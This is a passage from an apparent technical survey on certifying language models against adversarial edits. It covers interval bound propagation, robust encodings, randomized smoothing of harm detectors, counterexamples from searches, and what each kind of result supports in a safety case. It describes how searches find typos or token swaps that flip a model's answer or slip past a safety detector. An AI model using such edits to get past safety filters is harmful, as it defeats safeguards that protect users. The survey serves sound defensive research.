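The bound of 10^264 is too large to give a useful guarantee, but it doesn't show that the model is sensitive either, because it is only an upper bound. The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the model's true constant. Suppose one layer stretches vectors tenfold horizontally and shrinks them tenfold vertically, and the next does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together return every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The product is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

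The activations suggest that something similar happens in the trained model. None exceeded 160 in magnitude on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so on such texts, replacing one token with another can change an activation by at most 320, far less than the bound permits. Showing that a model is sensitive requires a lower bound, for example from a search for harmful edits. The true constant lies between the two bounds, which for this model differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

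Enforcing a bound can make simpler architectures more robust in practice. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of about 7,619. Both were right on about 45% of unaltered images, but the classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when the researchers searched for harmful changes to the images. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, know of no transformer with guarantees as strong as those available for convolutional networks, the traditional design for images. Methods that certify a single input do not need a constant that holds everywhere.

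### Smooth functions through isolated points

All these bounds apply to functions of real-valued vectors, but a user can enter only tokens. DeMillo and Lipton proved that every program agrees with some smooth function on its legal states, so continuity alone implies little about how a model behaves on tokens.

For example, the parity function, which is 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones, jumps at every step. The smooth function sin²(πx/2) has the same values at whole numbers and a Lipschitz constant of π/2. For any table of answers, we can place a smooth bump of the right height over each legal input and make it narrow enough not to reach any other input. The sum of the bumps is smooth and reproduces the whole table.

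A proof that a language model is continuous in its embeddings therefore doesn't restrict its answers to actual texts, but an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant does. If two texts are a distance d apart in embedding space and their outputs differ by D, the constant is at least D/d. If the constant is at most L, then D can be at most Ld.

A trained model could still behave more regularly between tokens than a collection of bumps. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* by giving tokens a "duration". A token with a duration of 0.5 gets half its usual attention weight before normalization, and the model is unchanged when every token has a duration of 1.

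In one test, Llama-3-8B was asked how many fruits are mentioned in a sentence made up of the word "apple" four times. It answered 4 when the tokens had normal durations. As the researchers shortened the four tokens, its most probable answer changed to 3, then 2, then 1, with the probabilities shifting smoothly. Over 200 similar counting tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than the one expected if only the number of tokens mattered. In another test, shortening the tokens of "13" in "24 and 13" made Llama-2-13B shift from a sum beginning with 3 to one beginning with 2, as if the second number had a single digit.

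The smooth shifts follow from the formulas, since attention is a continuous function of the durations. Surprisingly, the answers in between make sense, even though the models were not trained on shortened tokens. This is evidence that trained models have a regular structure between tokens, although the chosen answer still jumps from one whole number to the next.

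## Proofs that no small edit changes the answer

Global Lipschitz bounds for transformers are usually too large to be useful, but a certificate only has to cover the inputs close to a given one. Researchers have certified models against misspellings, synonym swaps and replaced tokens, but mostly for classifiers and often for only a few edits.

### What a failed search leaves open

Robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which a model answers correctly on every text in the neighbourhood. A search can miss a harmful edit, so accuracy under search may be too high. A proof can fail on a text that is in fact safe, so the share of texts with a proof, called certified accuracy, may be too low. The true figure lies between them:

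certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under search

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how much a search can miss by using neighbourhoods small enough to check completely. One of their classifiers read sentences from film reviews character by character and judged their sentiment. An edit could replace up to three letters, each with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so the number of edited versions is

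26 + (26 × 25)/2 + (26 × 25 × 24)/6 = 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951

The table compares four ways of training this classifier. The search was HotFlip, the gradient-guided method of Ebrahimi and colleagues.

| Training | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy under search | Accuracy with every version checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
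| With typos found by HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| For certification | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The classifier trained on HotFlip's typos seemed almost immune to typos when tested with HotFlip, but its robust accuracy was only 25.8%. Training had protected it only against typos that HotFlip could find, and HotFlip had missed edits as simple as "sern" for "seen" and "tour" for "your".

The search missed much less in smaller neighbourhoods. When Huang and colleagues allowed up to three synonym swaps instead, each sentence had at most 5,136 versions. The classifier trained on HotFlip's edits scored 76.8% when tested by search and 74.6% when tested on every version.

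Checking every version soon takes too much computation as more changes are allowed. The longest news article in a second dataset had 721 changeable characters. That gives about 260,000 versions with up to two changes and 62 million with up to three, so Huang and colleagues stopped at two.

### Interval bound propagation

The last row of the table comes from a classifier trained to suit interval bound propagation, a method that covers all the versions without running the model on each. Layer by layer, the method computes an interval for every number inside the network that contains the number's value for every text in the neighbourhood. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed edit can change the answer.

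Suppose a tiny classifier reads one word, "great", and an edit may replace it with "good" or "fine". The three words have embeddings (x, y) of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 1), so x lies between 2 and 3 and y between 1 and 2. The classifier computes two intermediate numbers and a score, and a score above zero means "positive".

| Number | great | good | fine | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = max(0, x − y) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
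| b = max(0, x + y − 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| score = a − b + 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 to 5 |

The lowest possible score combines the smallest a with the largest b, which gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. This is above zero, so the method certifies the word.

If the constant in the score is 1.5 instead of 3, the three words score 2.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The answer is still "positive" for all of them, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5, so the certificate fails. A score of −0.5 would require a = 0 and b = 2 at once, but only the point (2, 2) gives a = 0 and only (3, 2) gives b = 2. The method keeps only the ranges of a and b, so it treats them as independent.

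The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of combinations of edits. Huang and colleagues needed only two passes through the network for any sentence, one for the lower ends of the intervals and one for the upper ends. They also had to keep the intervals from covering texts in which every letter changes at once. If three single edits change the input vector x by a, b and c, the text with all three edits has the vector x + a + b + c. This is the average of x + 3a, x + 3b and x + 3c, so a region whose corners are the single edits, each made three times as large, contains every combination of three edits.

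Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, worked out intervals for the softmax inside attention. If each token's score lies between l and u, the largest possible weight of token c is

exp(u_c) / ( exp(u_c) + Σ_{j≠c} exp(l_j) )

With three tokens and scores between −1 and 1, each token's attention weight can lie between 0.06 and 0.79. The three upper limits add up to 2.36, although real attention weights add up to 1. The intervals for later layers must also cover these impossible combinations, so they keep widening. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the width grows exponentially with depth, and the intervals for BERT were too loose to use.

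### Training a model so that a proof succeeds

Interval bounds can also guide training. Jia and colleagues trained small classifiers to minimize

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the worst loss

where κ sets how much weight the worst case receives. They widened the intervals gradually during training, since using the full width from the start lowered certified accuracy by about 5 points.

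An edit could replace each word in a text with one of up to eight similar words. These substitutions gave the median IMDB film review 10^31 possible versions. The table shows the results for a convolutional network on IMDB and for a simpler model, which adds up word vectors, on the entailment dataset SNLI.

| Dataset and training | Clean text | Under search | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
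| IMDB, for certification | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, for certification | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

On the IMDB test sample, the robust accuracy of the specially trained network must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better search could have lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.8 points. For the network trained on random synonyms, the range was 0.3% to 35.2%. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic search took more than three hours.

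Certified training lowered clean accuracy by 8 points on IMDB and 4 on SNLI. The IMDB network scored only 86% on the reviews it had trained on, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Its remaining failures were mostly on reviews where the two labels had similar probabilities before the edit. It had given the correct label more than 70% probability in only 14% of these failures, compared with 92% of the ordinary network's failures. The ordinary network's failures are therefore much stronger evidence of a steep function.

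The certificates cover swaps from a list of similar words. That list is derived from the one Alzantot and colleagues used, so it may include words that aren't true synonyms. If a swap changes the correct answer, a certificate proves that the model gets the new text wrong, because the model's answer stays the same.

### One code for many misspellings

A simpler way to get a certificate is to make the model unable to tell the edited texts apart. Jia and colleagues considered doing this for synonyms by giving neighbouring words the same embedding. But because neighbours form chains, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would have shared one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

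The idea works better for misspellings. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones and colleagues sorted the 100,000 most frequent words into groups and gave each group one code. A program replaces every word with its group's code before passing the text to BERT. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. For example, "aet" could be a typo for "at" or "abet", so it gets the code for "at".

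The neighbourhood allowed one added, deleted or replaced letter, or one swap of two adjacent letters, in every word. The first and last letters of each word had to stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under these rules. But for 66% of the film-review sentences in one task, every version led to the same codes, so BERT received the same input and its answer could not change. Most other sentences led to only a few different sequences of codes, so the program could run BERT on all of them and compute the exact robust accuracy instead of a lower bound.

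| System | Clean text | Under search | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| BERT with the spelling corrector of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| BERT with codes | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

Averaged over six tasks, the codes lowered accuracy on clean text by 10 points because BERT can no longer distinguish words with the same code. The worst possible typos reduced accuracy by only another 5 points. Larger groups, which put all words connected by shared typos under one code, lowered clean accuracy to 72.7% and robust accuracy to 70.0%.

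Codes stop most misspellings from changing the embeddings the model looks up. Zhu and colleagues had linked such changes to much of the damage from typos. But the guarantee covers only misspellings within the neighbourhood, which excludes "doctro" for "doctor" because that swap changes the last letter.

### Randomized smoothing

Interval bounds depend on every layer of the network. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's answers, so it also works on large models that researchers can reach only through a company's interface. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer.

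Suppose the alteration hides each word independently with probability β, and the model gives the correct answer on a share p of the copies. Someone then replaces d words in the text. With probability β^d, the random masking hides all d changed positions, and the copy is identical to one made from the original text. The edit can affect only the other copies, which make up a share 1 − β^d. Even if it turned all of them against the correct answer, that answer would keep a share of at least

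p − (1 − β^d)

If this is above one half, the correct answer still wins the vote. The table shows the result for p = 0.95 when the masking hides 90% of the words.

| Replaced words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that the edit can affect | 10% | 19% | 27% | 34% | 41% | 47% |
| Vote that the correct answer must keep | 85% | 76% | 68% | 61% | 54% | 48% |

The certificate therefore covers any replacement of up to five words, without a search for the worst one. It requires measuring only p, the average performance on random copies of the original text. This average gives a worst-case guarantee because nearby texts share most of their random copies. Replacing one word can change the voting shares by at most 1 − β, so the smoothed system has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.1 per replaced word, even if the model inside it is very erratic.

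A tester can only estimate p. If 950 of 1,000 copies get the correct answer, a standard calculation gives 99% confidence that p is at least about 0.93. This is still enough for five words, but there is up to a 1% chance that an unlucky sample has produced a false certificate.

The heavy masking is a serious drawback. β must be above one half to guarantee a majority against even one replaced word. At β = 0.9, a 20-word sentence keeps two visible words on average. Two words may be enough to recognize a news story about football, but the masking will often hide a "not". Methods that alter words in other ways have a similar drawback. *Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms, gained some robustness but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

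The guarantee also applies only to the vote. The original model may still change its answer after a single edit, so an operator has to run the whole smoothed system to benefit from the guarantee.

### Certified sizes for large models

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to safety detectors, which are language models instructed to decide whether a request is harmful. They proved that the masking bound is the best possible given only p, and derived a slightly stronger bound for replacing tokens with random ones instead of masking them.

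With random replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified size of 2.02 tokens over 50 harmful requests. This means that, on average, the smoothed detector would provably still flag a request if someone replaced about two tokens anywhere in it.

This result depends on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector flags a request if its average harm score is at least 0.000046. The random replacement changed only 10% of the tokens. With masking at the same rate, even a perfect score could fall tenfold with each edit, to 0.0001 after four edits and below the threshold after five, so a certificate from masking could cover at most four tokens. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six representative set-ups, the average certified size fell to zero. A low threshold can also cause false alarms. They chose theirs by testing harmless requests, but did not estimate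 its false-alarm rate on a separate set.

Their other main figure, 6.41, comes from a detector based on Llama-3-8B. They added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request and randomly replaced tokens anywhere after the first ten, including in the padding. The certificate covers an average of 6.41 token substitutions in that region. It doesn't cover a suffix of arbitrary tokens that lengthens the text, although an earlier version of the abstract described 6.41 as an average suffix length. Neither certificate covers insertions or deletions in general.

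Chen and colleagues estimated that altering just over three tokens, on average, is enough to remove the harmful meaning from these short requests, so a detector that provably flagged every version with ten replaced tokens would also flag many harmless requests. The certified sizes were less impressive for longer texts. When they repeated each request five times, they estimated that its harmful meaning would survive an average of 14.6 substitutions, whatever they were, but the best certificate for the Llama detector covered only 6.84.

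The certificates also took a lot of computation, because Chen and colleagues used a million altered copies of each request. With 10,000 copies, the average certified size in the six set-ups would have fallen from about 1.6 to 1.4 tokens.

Some methods give weaker guarantees. A certificate in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) allows a stated share of altered versions to fail, which is 10% in the paper's main results. For a 100-character text with 9,400 equally likely single-character substitutions, such a guarantee would allow up to 940 harmful ones. It limits the average effect of edits, but a search could still find a harmful one.

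### When the altered copies keep the meaning

Hiding most of a text destroys information, so some methods use altered copies intended to keep its meaning. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-3.5 as the underlying model. Its method first uses a language model to reduce the text to its most informative words. It then makes 1,000 copies with random synonyms, groups them by similarity of meaning, and takes a vote within the largest group. The table shows the average certified edit size, in words.

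| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only (RanMASK) | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Masked words filled in by a language model (SelfDenoise) | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

These sizes are numbers of changes to the shortened text. One change to the original might lead the language model to keep different words, which could change the shortened text in several places.

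A more basic problem is that the masking argument relies on a hidden word leaving no trace in the copy, while a synonym leaves a trace of the word it replaces. If an edit replaces "thoughtful" with "rude", the altered copies may contain "impolite", which would never have appeared in copies of the original. The two texts then share fewer copies than the formula assumes. An edit could also change which group of copies is largest, and only that group votes. The formula in *CluCERT* includes a factor γ for the stability of the replacements, but this factor can only reduce the assumed effect of an edit. The sizes are therefore better read as estimates of stability than as proofs.

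### Certificates that searches contradicted

A search can refute a certificate by finding one harmful edit inside the certified neighbourhood, but it can't prove the certificate correct. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *CertMoE* on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. They certified the models with RanMASK and SelfDenoise, then searched for edits that changed the answer without exceeding the certified size. They also tested their own addition, CertMoE, which issues a certificate only if the router's choices stay within a limited pool of experts. The table shows the results on 100 film-review sentences, with RanMASK as the underlying method.

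| Model | Sentences certified by RanMASK | Certificates contradicted | Sentences certified with CertMoE | Certificates contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94% | 33% | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89% | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94% | 36% | 38% | 0% |

The true shares of false certificates may be higher than the 33% to 39% found, because the searches could have missed some harmful edits. The methods allowed a 10% chance of error, which is far too low to explain these shares.

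Routing can't make a valid certificate false, because the masking argument holds for every fixed function from texts to labels, and the whole model, router included, is such a function. The researchers blame the router because an edit can change which experts process a token, which in their view changes the function being tested. Routing does create strict mathematical discontinuities in embedding space, where a tiny change can swap one expert for another, and it can make a model more sensitive.

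Another possible explanation is that the certificates depend on a constant estimated from samples. The masking hid only 20% of the words, so a replaced word would remain visible in about 80% of the copies. A single edit could therefore reduce even a unanimous vote to 20%, and the masking argument alone could not certify a choice between two labels. The methods could issue certificates only because they multiply the possible shift in the vote by the estimated constant, without proving an upper limit for it. CertMoE uses the same masking rate and also estimates its constants, so its lower rate of contradictions is encouraging experimental evidence but not a proof.

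Phi-3.5-MoE has 42 billion parameters and uses 6.6 billion of them for each token. Size alone doesn't prevent smoothing, as the GPT-4o detector shows. The harder problem is finding a rate of alteration that leaves the model enough information to answer and still gives a valid bound.

### Verified regions and the sentences inside them

Interval methods start from a list of allowed edits and draw a region around their embeddings. Other researchers draw a small ball or cube around the embedding of a whole sentence, without first listing edits, and prove that a classifier gives every point inside the same label. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) showed in *NLP Verification* that such a proof may not cover any sentence except the original.

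Most points in a region of embedding space correspond to no sentence, a problem researchers call the embedding gap. A larger region contains more rewordings, but a proof that the answer stays the same throughout it is more likely to fail. A high share of verified regions is therefore weak evidence that rewording leaves the answer unchanged, unless researchers also test how many new rewordings fall inside those regions.

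A region can also contain sentences that should get a different answer. In one example, a chatbot must recognize when users ask whether it is human. Suppose a region surrounds the embedding of "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model asked to rephrase this sentence produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of the rephrased sentence falls in the same region, a proof that the classifier gives the original sentence's correct answer throughout the region guarantees that it misclassifies the rephrased one.

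Casadio and colleagues reduced the gap by drawing rectangular regions around a sentence and several of its rewordings, then rotating the rectangles to fit more closely. These regions were easier to verify than balls and cubes and contained more new rewordings. Training the classifier on difficult points inside the regions helped further. But the proofs cover only the classifier that reads the embeddings, not the program that turns sentences into embeddings, so researchers still have to test where that program places new sentences.

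### From labels to longer answers

Most certificates concern a choice among a few labels. A written answer is harder to certify because each token becomes input for the next. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains this problem for changes to a model's training data, but it also arises with edited prompts. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged, so it no longer applies if one of them changes.

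With greedy decoding, a tester could certify the first token, then the second given the first, and so on. The guarantee for the whole answer would cover only the smallest number of edits certified for any one token. In an answer of 200 tokens, a near tie between two candidates for one token could reduce that number to zero, even if both candidates led to equally good answers. If each token's certificate also had a 1% chance of error, those chances could add up to more than 100%, which would leave no guarantee for the whole answer.

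Requiring the same wording is also stricter than most users need, because many changes to an answer are harmless. Some small changes could matter a great deal, such as changing a dose from 2.2 to 2.3 grams. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative in which a judge marks each complete answer as acceptable or not, and smoothing certifies the share of acceptable answers. This turns open-ended text back into a choice between two labels, but the certificate then depends on the judge's accuracy. They expect useful bounds to remain difficult to obtain. Their experiments certified only the detectors that read the requests, not a chat model's answers.

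## What each kind of result supports in a safety case

A safety case explains, before a language model is deployed, how results like these relate to a claim about the model in use, so that other people can check the reasoning. The same result can be strong evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another. Much depends on whether anyone chooses the inputs to cause a failure.

### How claims rest on evidence

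*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation with three main parts. A claim is a statement about the world, evidence is data that bears on it, and an argument is the inference that connects the two. A fourth part, the defeater, is a reason to doubt one of the others.

Suppose a chatbot answers patients' questions about doses of medicine. Its developer claims that it gives dangerous answers to fewer than one in 10,000 queries, citing a test in which it gave none. The test supports this claim only if its queries resemble the ones patients will type, including their misspellings, if the graders can recognize dangerous answers, and if the developer deploys the same model that the testers used. Barrett and colleagues write such assumptions into the safety case as side-claims, so that reviewers can see where doubts might arise.

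Doubts can concern the claim, the evidence, or the argument connecting them. A trial in which the chatbot often gave dangerous answers would rebut the claim. Finding that graders had missed half of the dangerous answers would undermine the evidence. If the testers had corrected every typo before running the queries, the argument would be undercut, because the results might be accurate but would provide little evidence about patients who misspell words.

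### Testing software without continuity

In many branches of engineering, a successful test under severe conditions is good evidence of safety under milder ones. If a beam holds twice its normal load, engineers expect it to hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this reasoning needs continuity and an identifiable stress factor, and that software normally lacks both. Parnas had already made the point about continuity. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software". In their view, software fails from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from excessive stress.

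A language model's average accuracy falls as typos accumulate, but the number of typos is not a reliable stress factor for a single question, because edits correct some answers and spoil others. A model that answers correctly with eight typos may still fail with only one of them. Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that engineers can prove continuity for some small programs, but the known Lipschitz bounds for large language models are too loose to rule out such failures.

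Littlewood and Strigini wrote about requirements such as fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour in passenger aircraft. They asked what testers can conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of no failure in the next t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours. For an even chance of lasting 10^9 hours, the software would need to run for 10^9 hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. An observer who already trusts the software can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior belief. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours essentially has to believe that before the test begins.

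Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could justify such a strong belief. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A development method's good record is also limited evidence. After n successes in n projects, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of a product, not the product in the real world.

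Combining all this evidence raises confidence, but not by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method at the time could validate such extreme reliability requirements for complex software. One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need software that reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

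Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the test time for an aircraft system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^−9. A system at that limit fails about once in 10^10 hours, and testers would have to wait for at least one failure to estimate the failure rate.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
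|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The wait is so long because a flight computer receives at least ten inputs a second. If it received one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be only 16 days. Testers can run a language model on many queries at once, so the number of queries it will receive in use matters more than the number of hours.

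Developers could avoid this much testing by adding a separate filter if they could show that it fails independently of the model, but Butler and Finelli warned that feasible tests cannot establish this independence. If the model and the filter each fail on one query in 10,000, and do so independently, both fail on only one in 100 million. Suppose they actually fail together on one query in a million. A test of 30,000 queries would still show no joint failure 97% of the time, although the true rate is 100 times the claimed one. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models also share weaknesses. The typos that Gan and colleagues found by searching on Mistral-7B also lowered the accuracy of three other models.

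Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their message still valid after 20 years, but said they had never set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers make much longer tests feasible, so confidence depends more on whether testers can trust the test equipment and the method of judging answers.

Dick Hamlet argued in *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002) that it makes no sense to blame undependable software on a lack of continuity when the task is discontinuous. Many tasks are, and software is valuable partly because it can handle them. A tax program's output may have to jump at a threshold, just as the correct answer has to change between "Is 7 prime?" and "Is 8 prime?" Hamlet's argument is a good reason for a safety case to include tests in which a small edit should change the answer. It doesn't justify a jump caused by an adversarial perturbation,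 because the correct answer then stays the same.

### What a test without failures establishes

Testers can estimate a failure rate without any continuity if they draw queries at random from the operational profile. Suppose they draw n queries independently and see no failures. If the true failure probability is q, the probability of such a clean test is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

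(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a system that translates ordinary language into a notation for engineering designs. All 604 test cases succeeded, which gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate. If the true rate were above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be less than 5%. The limit applies only to the mixture of cases and models in the test.

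With 30,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, so a service with 100 million queries a day could have up to 10,000 failures a day. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of a day without any failure is about 30,000/100,030,000, or 0.03%, for an observer with no prior knowledge. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the testers would need 300 million clean tests, or three days of traffic. For one failure a year, they would need about 110 billion.

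The derivation uses only the fact that each draw either fails or doesn't, so it doesn't assume that similar texts get similar answers. But the limit applies only to the profile the testers sampled.

Suppose that 0.1% of queries to the dose chatbot are in a language in which it fails 5% of the time, and that it never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.005%, and it has a 22% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. If the service becomes popular abroad and these queries rise to 10% of the total, the same model will fail 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times the limit, even though the original calculation was correct.

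The limit is also useless if someone selects the inputs, because a person who finds one failing query can send it repeatedly, and the failure rate for their queries may then be 100%.

Several less obvious mistakes can make the limit too low:

- The tests may not be independent. If 30,000 queries are 30 rewordings each of 1,000 questions, and the model fails on either all rewordings of a question or none, the test is worth only 1,000 draws and the limit is 0.3%.
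- The graders may miss failures. If they catch a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(s·n), so graders who catch half double it.
- The developer may test many versions and keep the one that passes. If 20 versions each fail on 0.01% of queries, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes 30,000 tests.

Repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look good creates a similar problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound on the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure the testers haven't yet seen. The bound stays valid no matter when the testers stop. It suits developers who fix or plan for each known kind of failure and mainly need to know what they have missed.

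Li and colleagues' bound builds on an older estimate of the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If testers run 10,000 sessions and see 40 kinds of failure once each, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 0.4%. The bound still requires test sessions drawn independently from the way people will use the system, although testers can correct for a known difference between the test and actual use. It doesn't cover new failures that a fix introduces. Littlewood and Strigini considered that risk serious enough to require a long failure-free test after every fix.

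### From a counterexample

Suppose a search finds a query in which writing "doctro" for "doctor" makes the dose chatbot recommend a dangerous dose. If people agree that the typo doesn't change the correct answer, and the error recurs when testers rerun the query, this one case refutes the claim that no single typo leads to a dangerous answer, however many tests the chatbot has passed. If the testers also know how much the output probabilities changed, they have a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and that bound limits how far they can extend any successful test to nearby texts.

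Whether the chatbot is dangerous in ordinary use depends on how often patients type this query with this typo. The counterexample doesn't show how often that happens, because the search looks for edits regardless of how common they are. Testers can't calculate a failure rate from even a hundred such counterexamples unless they know the probability of each one.

Correcting the answer to this one query doesn't restore the original claim either. A developer who trains the chatbot on "doctro" has evidence about that spelling, but other typos may have the same effect.

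### From a search that found nothing

A failed search supports the claim that testers did not find a harmful edit with a particular method and amount of computing time. It doesn't establish that no harmful edit exists, but it can help testers compare two versions of a system or estimate how much effort an attacker with the same methods would need.

Barrett and colleagues describe measures of how much a piece of evidence should raise confidence. If C is the claim and E the evidence, two of them are

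P(C | E) − P(C) and log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Both are zero if the evidence doesn't change the probability of the claim. Huang and colleagues' experiment on keyboard typos lets us calculate these probabilities, because they checked every edited version of each sentence as well as searching with HotFlip. Let C be the claim that the classifier answers every version of a sentence correctly, and let E be the fact that HotFlip found no failure. The table starts from sentences the classifier labelled correctly before any edits.

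| Training | P(C), before the search | P(C \| E), after the search found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 28% |
| With random typos | 17% | 36% |
| With typos found by HotFlip | 33% | 34% |
| For certification | 99% | 100% |

For the ordinary classifier, a failed search raised the probability that a sentence was safe by 15 percentage points, but the sentence was still more likely to be unsafe than safe. For the classifier trained on HotFlip's own typos, a failed search raised it by less than 2 points, because that classifier had learned to withstand this particular search.

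According to Barrett and colleagues, a second piece of evidence adds most when, even given the first, it would be surprising if the claim were false. Repeating the same search therefore adds little, and a search by a different team with a different method adds more. A safety case that relies on failed searches should also report whether the developer used the same kind of search in training, and how often the search finds harmful edits that testers have planted or already know about.

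### From a low average failure rate

A low average failure rate supports a forecast of how many failures will occur over many queries from the same profile. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure probability by the expected number of queries, and reports that models with similar safety benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in predicted failures. The forecast also depends on whether failures include only harmful answers, or also gibberish and cases where the model should have refused.

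In one of that paper's experiments, each model produced 9,000 answers to 90 prompts. This gives a good estimate of the average over those 90 prompts, but they are a small sample of what users might write. The forecast will hold in use only if the prompts represent the operational profile, and repeating each one 100 times doesn't make them more representative.

A low average failure rate doesn't support the claim that a given patient's question is safe in every reasonable spelling. The failures may be spread so that almost every question has one harmful variant. They may also affect mainly one group of users, such as people who write in a second language. In the earlier example, before the service grew, the dose chatbot failed 5% of the time in one language, 1,000 times its overall rate. Reporting only the overall rate would have hidden this.

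### From a certificate

A valid certificate supports the claim that no edit in the stated neighbourhood of a text changes the system's answer. Testing can't establish this when the neighbourhood is too large to check in full. The certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, so the chatbot could be certified to give the same dangerous dose for every spelling the certificate covers. It also doesn't cover added words if the neighbourhood contains only substitutions.

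Testers can combine certificates with random sampling. If they drew 30,000 queries from the operational profile and obtained a valid certificate of a correct answer for every one, the 95% upper limit on the share of queries without such a certificate would be 0.01%. This limit would hold even if someone made the worst allowed edit to each query, as long as nobody chose the queries. Current results are far from this. The film-review classifier that Jia and colleagues trained for certification had certificates for only 74.2% of its test texts.

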